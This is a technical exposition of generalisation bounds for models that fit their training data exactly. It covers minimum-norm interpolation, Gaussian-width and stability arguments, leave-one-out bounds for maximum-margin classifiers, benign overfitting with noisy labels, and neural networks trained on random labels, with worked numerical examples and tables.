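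The formula includes L(ŵ), so it cannot explain why ŵ itself predicts well. For that, Zhou and colleagues start from w̃, the exact fit with the lowest expected loss. In the example, w̃ uses the true signal coefficient and puts all the noise into the weak features, which gives a loss of σ². Because w̃ has the lowest loss of all exact fits, moving away from it along any h with Xh = 0 has no first-order effect on the loss. Any exact fit with norm at most ‖w̃‖ lies within 2√(‖w̃‖² − ‖ŵ‖²) of w̃, so its loss is at most

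L(w̃) + 4κ(‖w̃‖² − ‖ŵ‖²).

The two squared norms are about 101 and 100.98, so this bound is about 1.0008, compared with the actual loss of 1.0002. The minimum-norm interpolator predicts well here because another exact fit with only a slightly larger norm predicts extremely well, which leaves little room for a bad exact fit with a norm between theirs. Calculating the bound requires the true rule and the covariance matrix, so it explains the loss but cannot be used to estimate it in practice.

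### Gaussian width and the weak variance

Koehler and colleagues extend this approach to every covariance matrix, if the features are Gaussian. They measure the size of a class of models by its Gaussian width, which is the largest value of |⟨s, H⟩| among the models s in the class, averaged over random vectors H with independent standard normal entries. They first multiply each model by Σ^(1/2) to account for the unequal variances. Their bound is then roughly the squared width of the resulting class divided by n.

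The idea of the proof is short. Let v = Σ^(1/2)(w − w*), where w* is the true coefficient vector, so that L(w) = σ² + ‖v‖². An exact fit satisfies Zv = ε, where Z is a matrix of independent standard normal variables and ε is the vector of label errors. A theorem by Gordon allows us to bound the worst exact fit by solving a simpler problem, in which two Gaussian vectors, G and H, replace the matrix. The condition for an exact fit then becomes

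‖G‖v‖ − ε‖ ≤ |⟨H, v⟩|.

The square of the left side is close to n(‖v‖² + σ²) = nL(w), so the loss is at most about ⟨H, v⟩²/n. The width limits how large this can be.

For a norm ball the squared width is at most B² times the sum of all the variances, which equals B²E‖x‖² for features with mean zero. Koehler and colleagues improve on this by splitting the directions into a few strong ones and many weak ones. A large sample determines the few strong coefficients accurately, so only the weak variance needs to appear:

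L(w) ≤ (1 + γ) B² (sum of the weak variances)/n

for every exact fit with norm at most B. The correction γ is small if there are few strong directions compared with n and the weak variance is spread over many directions. The table gives the main term, without γ, for the example with 10,000 examples. The signal feature there is not Gaussian, but the calculation of the norm is the same.

| Weak variance λ | Squared norm of the fit | Bound using the full length of x | Bound using the weak variance | Actual loss |
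|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.0001 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1.10 | 1.001 | 1.0001 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.0002 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.008 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

Leaving out the signal part of each input removes the factor of two at λ = 1 but does not help at λ = 10,000, where the fit shrinks the signal coefficient too much. The guarantee also needs a large sample, because the correction γ contains a constant of up to 66. With a constant of 66, one strong direction and δ = 1/4, bringing γ down to 0.1 would require about two million examples.

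To complete the argument without measuring the norm, Koehler and colleagues show that ‖ŵ‖ is at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), where T is the sum of the weak variances. Combining the two results gives

L(ŵ) ≤ (1 + γ)(1 + η)(σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))²,

where η is small if the weak variance is spread over many more than n directions. The conditions for benign overfitting are nearly those of the effective-rank theorem. The difference is that the total variance no longer has to be small compared with n, only the weak variance, so a few very strong directions do no harm. At n = 10,000 and λ = 100 the squared term is 1.21, against 1.01 in the table, because the proof adds the norms of the signal and noise parts instead of their squares.

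The Gaussian assumption matters for some norms. Koehler and colleagues use the same method to show that the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients overfits benignly when the number of weak features is more than exponential in n. Barzilai and Shamir keep the same covariance matrix and use more than 2n·2ⁿ features, but let each feature take only two values, and the fit fails. So the two results of Koehler and colleagues cannot both extend to all well-behaved features, although for the Euclidean norm the same conditions for benign overfitting carry over.

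### Bounds that use only the learned model

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, show that a bound on excess loss will be far too loose on some problems if it depends only on the learned model, the sample size n and the confidence δ. The bound can use the norm of the model or any other property of it, but it must be valid for every distribution of moderate scale and grow by no more than a constant factor when the sample at most doubles. For any such bound, they construct problems with Gaussian inputs where the excess loss of the minimum-norm interpolator is at most a constant divided by √n, while the bound stays above a positive constant at least half the time, for most sample sizes.

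The proof compares two problems that lead to the same models. For the harmful one, we draw 2n inputs from a Gaussian distribution with one strong feature and about n² very weak ones. We treat this list as the entire population, so training inputs and new inputs both come from it, with fresh label noise each time. A training sample of about 1.39n draws contains about n different inputs, which is half the list, and about 35% of the list appears exactly once. At each input that appears once, any exact fit has an expected loss of 2σ² on a new label, which is σ² above the minimum, so the overall excess loss is at least about 0.35σ².

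Some inputs appear several times with different labels, so no model can fit the sample exactly. The algorithm minimises the training loss by predicting the average label at each repeated input. It would return the same model if it received each of the n distinct inputs once, with its average label.

In the benign problem, the inputs come directly from the Gaussian distribution and never repeat, and the labels have the same distribution as the averages. The learned models have exactly the same distribution as in the harmful problem, but new inputs lie far from the training inputs and the excess loss is small. A bound that depends only on the model and the sample size must be large in the harmful problem to be valid there, so it is also large in the benign one. The condition on how fast the bound may grow is needed because the two samples have different sizes, 1.39n and n.

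A bound that also uses the training inputs can distinguish the problems, because 1.39n draws with only n different inputs contain obvious repeats. The training loss is zero in the benign problem but positive in the harmful one, so the bounds of Zhou, Koehler and their colleagues for exact fits do not apply to the harmful problem. The sample-dependent bound, which also uses the new inputs and labels, does not apply there either, because new inputs repeat old ones with different labels.

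### Replacing one training example

Another way to avoid uniform convergence is to measure how much the learned model changes when we replace one training example. Bousquet and Elisseeff developed this approach, called algorithmic stability, in 2002. An algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter β if replacing any one training example changes the loss on any example, in the training set or not, by at most β.

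Stability limits the gap between expected and in-sample loss. Suppose we replace training example i with a fresh one and retrain. The new model has not seen the old example, so its expected loss on that example is an out-of-sample loss. The expected gap therefore equals the average increase in the loss on example i when we replace it, which is at most β.

An interpolating learner has zero loss on example i before the replacement, so the average increase in that loss equals the out-of-sample loss. When labels are noisy, the out-of-sample loss is at least σ², so β is too. The worst case is larger still in the weak-feature example. With 10,000 examples and λ = 1, changing one label from 2 to 0 changes the signal coefficient, and the predictions at almost all new inputs, by about 0.0002. But the prediction at the changed input moves by 2, and the loss on the old label rises from 0 to 4. So β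 is at least 4, although the gap is only about 1.

The average increase gives the right answer, but it is no easier to calculate than the out-of-sample loss. Raginsky and Recht cite a result by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that stability is necessary and sufficient for generalisation in many probabilistic models of learning. This is consistent with the example, because the loss changes little at most inputs, so a suitable average of the change can be small.

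Other measures of stability use the change in the model itself. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) cites a result by Rangamani and colleagues that the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the kernel matrix controls the stability of kernel interpolation. In the example this eigenvalue is λ, so changing a label by 2 moves the coefficient vector by at most 2/√λ. At λ = 1 the actual change is almost exactly 2, twice the norm of the true coefficient vector, but nearly all of it is in weak features that have no effect on new inputs.

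Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, follows the change through training. Suppose two training runs differ in one example, and let Δₜ be a distance between their models after t steps that limits the difference in loss at every input. If each step satisfies

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ aₜΔₜ + bₜ,

then adding up the contributions of all the steps gives a limit on the final distance, which Katende calls a certificate. For instance, with aₜ = 0.9 and bₜ = 0.01 at every step, the certificate never exceeds 0.1. The expected gap is at most a constant times the certificate for the worst replacement.

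Katende also argues that in some cases of benign overfitting, this certificate cannot be small for typical samples. The proof is only a sketch, based on directions that barely affect the average loss but do affect individual predictions. A more direct argument gives a stronger conclusion, which holds for every interpolating learner whose labels can vary at a given input, whether or not its overfitting is benign. If we change one label from y to y′ and both trained models fit their data exactly, their predictions at that input differ by |y − y′|, and the loss on the old label rises by (y − y′)². The distance must account for this difference, so the certificate is at least (y − y′)² divided by the constant.

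## Maximum-margin classifiers

Stability arguments are of little use for models that fit noisy numerical labels exactly, but they work better for classification. A classifier only has to get the sign of each label right, so its training constraints are inequalities. Deleting one training example at a time then gives a bound on out-of-sample error. The bound depends on the norm of the fit and holds at each individual sample size.

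### Norm and margin

Let every label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of f(x), so a prediction is correct when yf(x) is positive. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) chooses the function of smallest norm for which yf(x) is at least 1 on every training example. The 1 fixes the scale of f, because if the constraint were only yf(x) > 0, we could shrink any solution towards zero without changing its predictions.

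The hinge loss, max(1 − yf(x), 0), is zero exactly when the constraint yf(x) ≥ 1 holds. The SVM is therefore an interpolating learner under this loss, although yf(x) may exceed 1 at some training points. The minimum-norm interpolator of the same labels also satisfies the constraints, so its norm is at least as large as the SVM's.

For a linear classifier w of length 1, the margin is the smallest value of y(w·x) over the training examples. A positive margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Dividing w by its positive margin gives a function that satisfies the SVM's constraints and has norm 1/margin. Dividing any function that satisfies the constraints by its norm gives a classifier of length 1 with margin at least 1/norm. The smallest norm that satisfies the constraints is therefore 1 divided by the largest margin.

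Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−yf(x))), also converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier when a linear function can separate the classes.

### Leaving out one example

The proof of the bound uses a second optimisation problem, called the dual. Let uᵢ be the measurement that returns f(xᵢ). Give each example a weight αᵢ ≥ 0 and define

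G(α) = Σ αᵢ − ½‖Σ αᵢyᵢuᵢ‖².

For any function f that satisfies the constraints,

Σ αᵢ ≤ Σ αᵢyᵢ⟨uᵢ, f⟩ ≤ ½‖Σ αᵢyᵢuᵢ‖² + ½‖f‖²,

so G(α) is at most ½‖f‖². At the best weights βᵢ, the two sides are equal and the SVM solution is f̂ = Σ βᵢyᵢuᵢ. Substituting this into G gives Σβᵢ − ½‖f̂‖² = ½‖f̂‖², so the weights add up to the squared norm. Only examples with yf̂(x) exactly 1 can have positive weight, and these are the support vectors.

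Let f̂₋ᵢ be the SVM trained without example i, and let hᵢ be its hinge loss on that example. We can bound the norm of f̂₋ᵢ in terms of the norm of the SVM trained on all the examples, and vice versa.

First, keep the weights of f̂₋ᵢ and give example i a weight γ. When hᵢ is positive, this gives ½‖f̂‖² ≥ ½‖f̂₋ᵢ‖² + γhᵢ − ½γ²‖uᵢ‖². The best choice is γ = hᵢ/‖uᵢ‖², which yields

hᵢ² ≤ ‖uᵢ‖² (‖f̂‖² − ‖f̂₋ᵢ‖²).

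Next, take the weights of f̂ and delete βᵢ. The remaining weights are allowed in the smaller problem, and they show that ‖f̂‖² − ‖f̂₋ᵢ‖² is at most βᵢ²‖uᵢ‖². Together, the two inequalities give hᵢ ≤ ‖uᵢ‖²βᵢ. If every measurement has norm at most R, adding over all examples gives the leave-one-out bound:

(1/n) Σ hᵢ ≤ R²‖f̂‖²/n.

Raginsky and Recht prove this bound for any separable data set, and note that Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved it for independent draws in their 1974 book. With R = 1 and 10,000 examples, a margin of 0.1 gives a squared norm of 100 and an average left-out loss of at most 1%. A margin of 0.01 gives a squared norm of 10,000 and a bound of 1, which is the loss of a classifier that always outputs zero.

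The bound can be exact. If the n inputs are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, every weight is 1 and the squared norm is n. A classifier trained without one of the inputs predicts 0 on it, so the loss on each left-out input is 1, which equals the bound.

In regression we had to average over sample sizes, but for maximum-margin classifiers we can use the sum of the weights instead. The minimum-norm interpolator f̂ = Σ αᵢuᵢ has squared norm Σ αᵢyᵢ, and its error on a left-out example is αᵢ times the squared distance from uᵢ to the span of the other measurements. Some products αᵢyᵢ may be negative, so the terms from large errors can cancel in the squared norm. If none is negative, the interpolator is the SVM.

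### From left-out examples to an error rate

If all examples are drawn independently from one distribution, training on n examples and testing on a new one is equivalent to drawing n + 1 examples and leaving one out. A wrong prediction has hinge loss of at least 1, so if some function f of norm B satisfies yf(x) ≥ 1 on every example the distribution can produce, the probability of error is at most R²B²/n. Raginsky and Recht print the condition as yf(x) ≥ 0, which can't be right, because the zero function satisfies it with B = 0 and the bound would then imply zero error on any data.

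No learning algorithm can do much better than the upper bound on every such problem. Take d = R²B² perpendicular inputs of length R. Whatever their labels, some function f of norm B has yf(x) = 1 on all of them. Let d − 1 of the inputs have probability 1/n each and the last one have the rest, and choose the labels by coin tosses. A sample of size n will miss about 1/e of the rare inputs, and any algorithm has to guess their labels, so its expected error is about (d − 1)/(2en). For R = 1, B = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 0.18%, compared with an upper bound of 1%.

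These are averages over training samples, and a particular sample may be unlucky. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, describe the extension to a tight high-probability bound as an open problem since 1974, and offer a proof that the SVM attains the best possible rate. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, give a new proof that does not rely on an earlier claim about support vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ, if the sample is separable, the error is at most

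(648/n)(r²‖f̂‖² + ln(1/δ)),

where r is the length of the longest training input. Everything on the right can be read off the training sample.

The proof shows that, among n + ℓ randomly drawn examples with inputs of length at most 1, there are at most e^(8k + 2ℓ) groups of ℓ that an SVM trained on the other n would misclassify completely while having squared norm at most k. When n is large, these are a tiny share of all possible groups. Every group is equally likely to be the test set, so such an SVM rarely misclassifies ℓ new examples in a row, and its error rate is therefore rarely high. The bound's constant limits its practical use. At margin 0.1, with r = 1 and 99% confidence, the bound drops below 1 only after about 68,000 examples.

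### A separate test sample

Raginsky and Recht also bound the loss on m new labelled examples. Let hⱼ be the hinge loss of the trained SVM f̂ on new example j, let f̂₊ be the SVM trained on both samples, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the new examples' kernel matrix. Then

(1/m) Σ hⱼ² ≤ (λ/m)(‖f̂₊‖² − ‖f̂‖²).

The proof gives each new example a weight γⱼ in the dual of the combined problem, which shows that half the norm increase is at least Σγⱼhⱼ − ½λΣγⱼ². Choosing γⱼ = hⱼ/λ makes this lower bound Σhⱼ²/(2λ), which gives the theorem. The weights printed in the paper are twice as large, which makes the two terms cancel and the lower bound zero.

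The factor λ/m does not depend on how close the new inputs are to the old ones, and we cannot replace it with the dissimilarity D² from the regression bound. Suppose the training sample is the input (1, 0) with label +1, so f̂ = (1, 0). A new input (0.5, 0) with label +1 gets the score 0.5 and has hinge loss 0.5, even though D is zero because the new input lies in the span of the training input. Fitting the new example requires f̂₊ = (2, 0), which gives the old input a score of 2. An interpolator would have to keep that score at 1, and the proof of the regression bound depends on both fits agreeing at every training measurement. Here λ is 0.25 and the squared norm rises by 3, so the theorem bounds the squared hinge loss of 0.25 by 0.75.

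### Counting mistakes along a sequence

For minimum-norm interpolation of ±1 labels, Liang and Recht bound the number of mistakes over any data sequence by R²‖f̂‖², where f̂ is the final fit (see the section on the sample-dependent bound). The perceptron, a much older algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake, makes at most R²/margin² mistakes on separable data. The interpolator's norm is at least 1/margin, so its bound is never smaller than the perceptron's. But the interpolator has a closed formula, and we can calculate its norm in advance for some models of the data.

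Liang and Recht test their bound on generative models of data and give no experiments on real data. In the simplest model, an input is its label times a fixed vector of length μ, plus Gaussian noise of total variance 1 spread over ψn features. For large n and ψ > 1, the squared norm of the fitted classifier is at most about ψ/((ψ − 1)μ²), however many examples there are. With μ = 1 and ψ = 2, the learner makes at most 8 mistakes in total. The true number is smaller, because after one example the classifier gives most new inputs a score of about one half with the correct sign.

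The paper's case for using squared loss in practice relies on Shankar and colleagues, who found that more elaborate classification methods had no advantage on popular data sets.

### What flipped labels do to the margin

A single wrong label can greatly reduce a large margin. If the nearly parallel inputs (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) from the earlier example are both labelled +1, the SVM's weight vector has a squared norm of 1.02 and the margin is 0.99. Flipping the second label changes the weight vector to (1, −7), which raises the squared norm to 50 and reduces the margin to 0.14.

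Random flips have the same effect on a large sample. Suppose each label is wrong with probability q, below one half. If the true class is +1 and a classifier gives the input a score t between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss on the noisy label is

(1 − q)(1 − t) + q(1 + t).

This is lowest at t = 1, where it equals 2q, and scores outside the interval give no lower value. The average left-out loss is therefore at least 2q in expectation, and so is the leave-one-out bound. With 10% wrong labels, R = 1 and 10,000 examples, the expected squared norm is at least 2,000, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.02. The bound is then at least 20%, while the best classifier gets 10% of new labels wrong. This holds for any choice of features, so the bound cannot show that a classifier fitted to noisy labels is nearly optimal.

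The corresponding figure for interpolation is higher. Liang and Recht show that the expected squared norm of the fit is at most ‖η‖² + Σ(1 − η(xᵢ)²)/r², where η(x) is the expected label at x and r is the smallest distance from any training measurement to the span of the others. When labels are flipped at random with probability q, 1 − η² is 4q(1 − q), which is 0.36 for q = 0.1. The bound on the mistake rate is then at least 36%, and larger if r is below R.

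### Noisy labels in many dimensions

The actual error can still be close to q. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, study inputs of the form x = ỹμ + z, where ỹ is the true class, μ is a fixed vector, and z consists of p independent noise features (possibly rotated) without heavy tails. An adversary may choose which labels are wrong, as long as they make up a small enough share q of the distribution. If p is at least a large constant times both n‖μ‖² and n² ln n, and ‖μ‖² at least a large constant times ln n, the maximum-margin classifier separates the noisy training sample with high probability, and its error is at most

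q + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p)

for some constant c > 0.

A simplified calculation of our own shows the mechanism. Treat the noise parts of the n training inputs as perpendicular to one another and to μ, each with squared length p. Let s be the score that the fit gives to μ. An example with a correct label then needs weight (1 − s)/p to reach the value 1, and one with a flipped label needs (1 + s)/p. Solving for s gives

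s = (1 − 2q)a/(1 + a), with a = n‖μ‖²/p.

Since s is below 1, every weight is positive, and the SVM and the minimum-norm interpolator are the same function. A new input from class +1 has score s plus a random term with variance ‖f̂‖² = (n/p)(1 − (1 − 2q)s). The table uses 1,000 examples, a million Gaussian features and 10% wrong labels.

| ‖μ‖² | Mean score, class +1 | Standard deviation | Error on new noisy labels | Leave-one-out bound |
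|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 42% | 99% |
| 30 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 28% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.073 | 0.031 | 10.7% | 94% |
| 300 | 0.18 | 0.029 | 10.0% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.020 | 10.0% | 42% |

At ‖μ‖² = 100, the expected hinge loss on new labels is also 0.94, so the leave-one-out bound is accurate for hinge loss. It gives little information about classification errors, because a score of 0.07 has almost the same hinge loss as a score of zero, even though it is more than two standard deviations from zero on the correct side.

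Bounds that allow for a few badly placed examples do not help here either. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, prove a bound, tight up to constants, that depends on the fraction of training points with a given margin. It can therefore be small when most points have a large margin, even if a few do not. In our calculation every training point has exactly the same margin, so setting a few points aside would not give a larger one.

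Chatterji and Long's proof has to show that the mislabelled examples don't dominate the fit. It analyses gradient descent on the exponential loss, exp(−yf(x)), where each example contributes to the weight update in proportion to its current loss. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a step that reduces the loss on one example barely affects the others, and an example with a larger loss is corrected faster. The losses of any two examples therefore stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training. If few labels are wrong, the correct ones determine the direction of the fit, and the model uses the irrelevant features to fit the wrong ones.

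The direction does not need to be very accurate. Chatterji and Long give the example of 100 experts who are each right three times in four, independently. A majority vote is over 95% accurate even if we reverse the votes of 25 of them.

In their simulations, with 100 training examples, the training error was always zero. With 10% wrong labels and 50 relevant features that matched the true class 70% or 80% of the time, the test error first fell as they added irrelevant features and then rose slowly. The test error stayed constant when the number of relevant features grew as √p, but it approached the noise level when that number grew as p^0.55 or p^0.65. Jin proved in 2009 that in a related problem without label noise, learning is impossible when the number of relevant features grows no faster than √p and the sample size stays fixed.

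### When it fails

The bound of Chatterji and Long lacks a factor of n in its exponent. In the third row of the table, ‖μ‖⁴/p is only 0.01, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, although the error is 10.7%. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, derive the missing dependence on n. For Gaussian noise features with variances between fixed limits, and p well above n², they prove that overfitting is benign if ‖μ‖ is much larger than (p/n)^(1/4) and is not benign if ‖μ‖ is of that order or smaller. In the table the threshold is ‖μ‖² ≈ 32, where the error is still close to 28%. They also require only mild conditions on the moments of the noise, instead of light tails.

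Up to constants, the quantity that must vanish in their theorem is

qn/p + 1/‖μ‖² + p/(n‖μ‖⁴).

Our calculation gives the same three terms for the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean score. The last term grows with p, which explains why adding irrelevant features eventually raised the error in the simulations. The first term appears only with noisy labels and does not shrink as the signal gets stronger. When the signal is strong, fitting a wrong label requires a larger weight on that example. In the last row of the table, a mislabelled example has more than six times the weight of a correct one, but this does no harm there because n/p is only 0.001.

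These results concern classifiers without an intercept, a constant term in f. Adding an intercept is the same as giving every input the same extra feature, which makes the training inputs less close to perpendicular. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) proves that overfitting can still be benign under extra conditions, which are strictest for noisy labels. When the noise has equal variance in all directions, the conditions for the case without an intercept imply the extra conditions.

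The same fit can be a nearly optimal classifier and a poor regression model. At ‖μ‖² = 100, its expected squared loss on new labels is 0.89, compared with 1 for always predicting zero and 0.36 for the best possible predictor. Regression requires a score of the right size, while classification only requires the score to be large compared with its random variation. Liu and Xia turn this into a criterion for minimum-norm interpolation of ±1 labels, which compares the signal the fit retains with the contamination from irrelevant directions.

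Combining two groups of features changes both quantities, and not always in the same direction. Liu and Xia construct two groups that each give a nearly optimal classifier alone but a bad one together, and another two that fail alone but succeed together. In one construction, both groups fail at regression and classification, and combining them makes only classification succeed. In another, both groups succeed at both tasks, and combining them makes only regression fail. The effective-rank conditions that keep regression successful when we combine features therefore have no counterpart for classification.

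## Neural networks trained to zero loss

For linear and kernel models, we could write down the exact fit that training returns and calculate its norm, but we usually can't do either for a neural network. A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, max(z, 0). Training changes the weights of all the layers together. Networks with more weights than training examples can often classify every example correctly, even when the labels are random.

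### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Two of them, Inception and Alexnet, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The other two have one and three hidden layers, with 512 neurons in each layer. The researchers then gave every training image a random label and trained the networks again with the same settings. Both times they turned off the usual regularisers, such as weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) and random cropping of the images.

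| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Alexnet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

All four networks classified every training image correctly when the labels were true. With random labels, they classified all or nearly all of the training images correctly, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing among the ten classes. Training on random labels took only a few times longer than training on true ones. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10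 labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the proportion randomised.

Regularisers cannot be the main reason for good prediction, because the networks predicted well without them. On CIFAR-10, cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%. Regularisers mattered more on ImageNet, where removing them all lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%.

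*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the class of models training can reach is not simple. If it were, in-sample and out-of-sample error would have to be close. With random labels, out-of-sample error is high, but training error is almost zero. Yet the same networks predict well on true labels.

### The same images with different labels

The two runs use the same training and test images. The dissimilarity D does not depend on the labels, so it is also the same, whatever function space we use to define it. So only the norm increase in the sample-dependent bound can distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has memorised random labels.

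Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, work this out for networks with one very wide hidden layer. They train only the weights of that layer, starting from small random values, on inputs of length 1. Gradient descent on the squared loss then behaves almost like gradient descent with the kernel

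K(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′))/(2π).

Let H hold the kernel values between training inputs. After k steps with step size η, the vector of training errors is approximately (I − ηH)ᵏy. For losses that change no faster than the prediction does, the expected loss on new data is at most about

√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y/n).

The quantity yᵀH⁻¹y is the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator for this kernel, so this is a norm bound that we can compute before training the network.

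To see how the labels matter, consider two nearly identical images with x·x′ = 0.96. Each image has a kernel value of 0.5 with itself and 0.437 with the other, so H has eigenvalue 0.937 for equal labels and 0.063 for opposite ones. If both labels are 1, the squared norm is 2/0.937, or 2.1. If they are 1 and −1, it is 2/0.063, or about 32. With η = 1, gradient descent reduces the error to 1% in 2 steps for equal labels and in 71 for opposite ones. The eigenvalues therefore determine both the training speed and the norm. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues found that the true labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and that networks fit the true labels faster than random ones.

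The bound is also uninformative for random labels, as it should be. The diagonal entries of H are all 1/2, so its eigenvalues average 1/2 and their reciprocals average at least 2. For random labels of 1 and −1, the squared norm therefore averages at least 2n, and the bound at that value is at least 2, which is useless for an error rate. The averaged form of the sample-dependent bound, with R² = 1/2 here, gives at least 1, the loss of always predicting zero.

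The analysis covers only extremely wide networks. The theorem by Du and colleagues that guarantees zero training loss in this setting requires a width proportional to n⁶, among other factors. For 10,000 examples, n⁶ is 10²⁴. At such widths the kernel barely changes during training, so the theory does not describe networks that learn new features.

### What measured norms explain

The random-label experiment does not rule out norm bounds. Belkin points out that a data-dependent bound may still be informative for an exact fit if the lowest achievable error is small, as it probably is for clear photographs. A problem with true labels and added noise is a harder test for these bounds.

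Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, tested kernel classifiers on six real and two synthetic data sets. Classifiers that fitted every noisy label still performed close to the best possible, and stopping the training early improved them only slightly. Belkin, Ma and Mandal also proved that with noisy labels and a smooth kernel, such as the Gaussian, the norm of any fit with zero classification error and a fixed margin grows almost exponentially with the sample size. Most error bounds based on the norm therefore diverge as the sample grows, even though the actual error does not.

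Heavy label noise leaves only a narrow range of values for a useful error bound. Suppose there are two classes and we replace 80% of the labels by coin tosses. The best classifier then gets 40% of new labels wrong, and guessing gets 50% wrong. An exact fit has zero training error, so a bound has to add between 0.4 and 0.5 to be both true and useful. Belkin reports that Laplace kernel interpolation stays very close to the best possible error at this noise level, and objects that a capacity term would need to "magically" account for the amount of noise.

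Later work has partly answered the objection. Fitting noise increases the norm, so the norm does contain information about the noise. For linear models with many weak features, the bounds of Zhou, Koehler and their colleagues have a constant close enough to 1 to use that information. These bounds do not cover the kernels in the experiments. When the number of input variables is fixed, the theory of kernel eigenvalues predicts that Gaussian kernels overfit catastrophically and Laplace kernels only mildly, whereas Belkin and colleagues found similar test performance for both. However, the prediction is for the limit of very large samples, and the experiments may not have been close to that limit.

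Norms from different function spaces are not comparable either. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method. The norm of the fit was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. After they transformed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the test error halved to 0.6%. They conclude that the minimum norm does not predict out-of-sample performance. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the transformation changes D as well as the norm. But the averaged form of the bound also rises as the test error falls. If R is 1 and n is 60,000, it goes from 0.8 to 2.5 after the transformation.

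For networks of ordinary width, researchers have tried to explain generalisation using various norms of the weights. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports several such measures for a convolutional network trained on parts of CIFAR-10. Every measure was higher for random labels than for true ones, and the difference grew with the size of the training set. Norms can therefore distinguish true labels from random ones, but the error bounds derived from them are enormous. In measurements from 2026, one of the best-known norm bounds was between about 2 × 10¹⁵ and 1.5 × 10¹⁶ for fully connected networks that misclassified about 2% of MNIST test images.

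### Why the bound does not transfer directly

The proof of the sample-dependent bound subtracts one exact fit from another and uses the fact that the difference is zero on every training measurement. This works for the functions that two networks compute, but not for their weights, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. If the weights of one exact fit are subtracted from those of another, a network with the resulting weights can have nonzero outputs at the training inputs.

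Two networks can compute the same function and have different weight norms. A ReLU neuron contributes v·max(w·x, 0) to the output. If we double w and halve v, the function stays the same but the sum of the squared weights can change. For one hidden layer we can avoid this by using the path norm, which adds up |v|‖w‖ over all neurons. We still need to know that training returns a function whose path norm is small, and that the function space with this norm has a small D.

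Networks can also fit the same data in very different ways. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs with d features. The construction chooses a direction a, sorts the training inputs by a·x, and places the bend of one ReLU neuron before each input. The output weights can then be solved one at a time in that order, because each neuron affects the output only at its own input and later ones.

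The direction a is almost arbitrary, and predictions depend on it. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 1) with label 1 and (2, 2) with label 2. With a = (1, 0), the construction can return max(x₁, 0), and with a = (0, 1) it can return max(x₂, 0). Both fit the data exactly and have the same path norm, but at the new input (3, 0) the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 0. In *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime*, Mücke and Steinwart (2025) prove more generally that among sufficiently large networks with zero training error, some have very good statistical guarantees and others fail in the worst possible way.

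### Bounds that need only local curvature

Raginsky and Recht extend their approach to losses that are not convex, so f may also stand for the weights of a network. They assume quadratic growth, which means that the in-sample loss rises at least as fast as c times the squared distance from the nearest minimiser, at least in the neighbourhood of the minimisers. Let κ be the largest rate at which the gap between out-of-sample and in-sample loss changes as we move away from a minimiser within that neighbourhood. If a model f in the neighbourhood has an out-of-sample loss within ε of the lowest possible, its distance from the nearest in-sample minimiser is at most

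κ/c + √(ε/c).

To see why, call this distance r. Moving from the nearest minimiser to f raises the out-of-sample loss by at most ε and changes the gap by at most κr, so the in-sample loss rises by at most κr + ε. By quadratic growth it rises by at least cr², so cr² ≤ κr + ε, which limits r. In linear regression with more features than examples, however, κ is usually infinite, because the exact fits form an unbounded set and the out-of-sample loss gets steeper without limit as we move along it.

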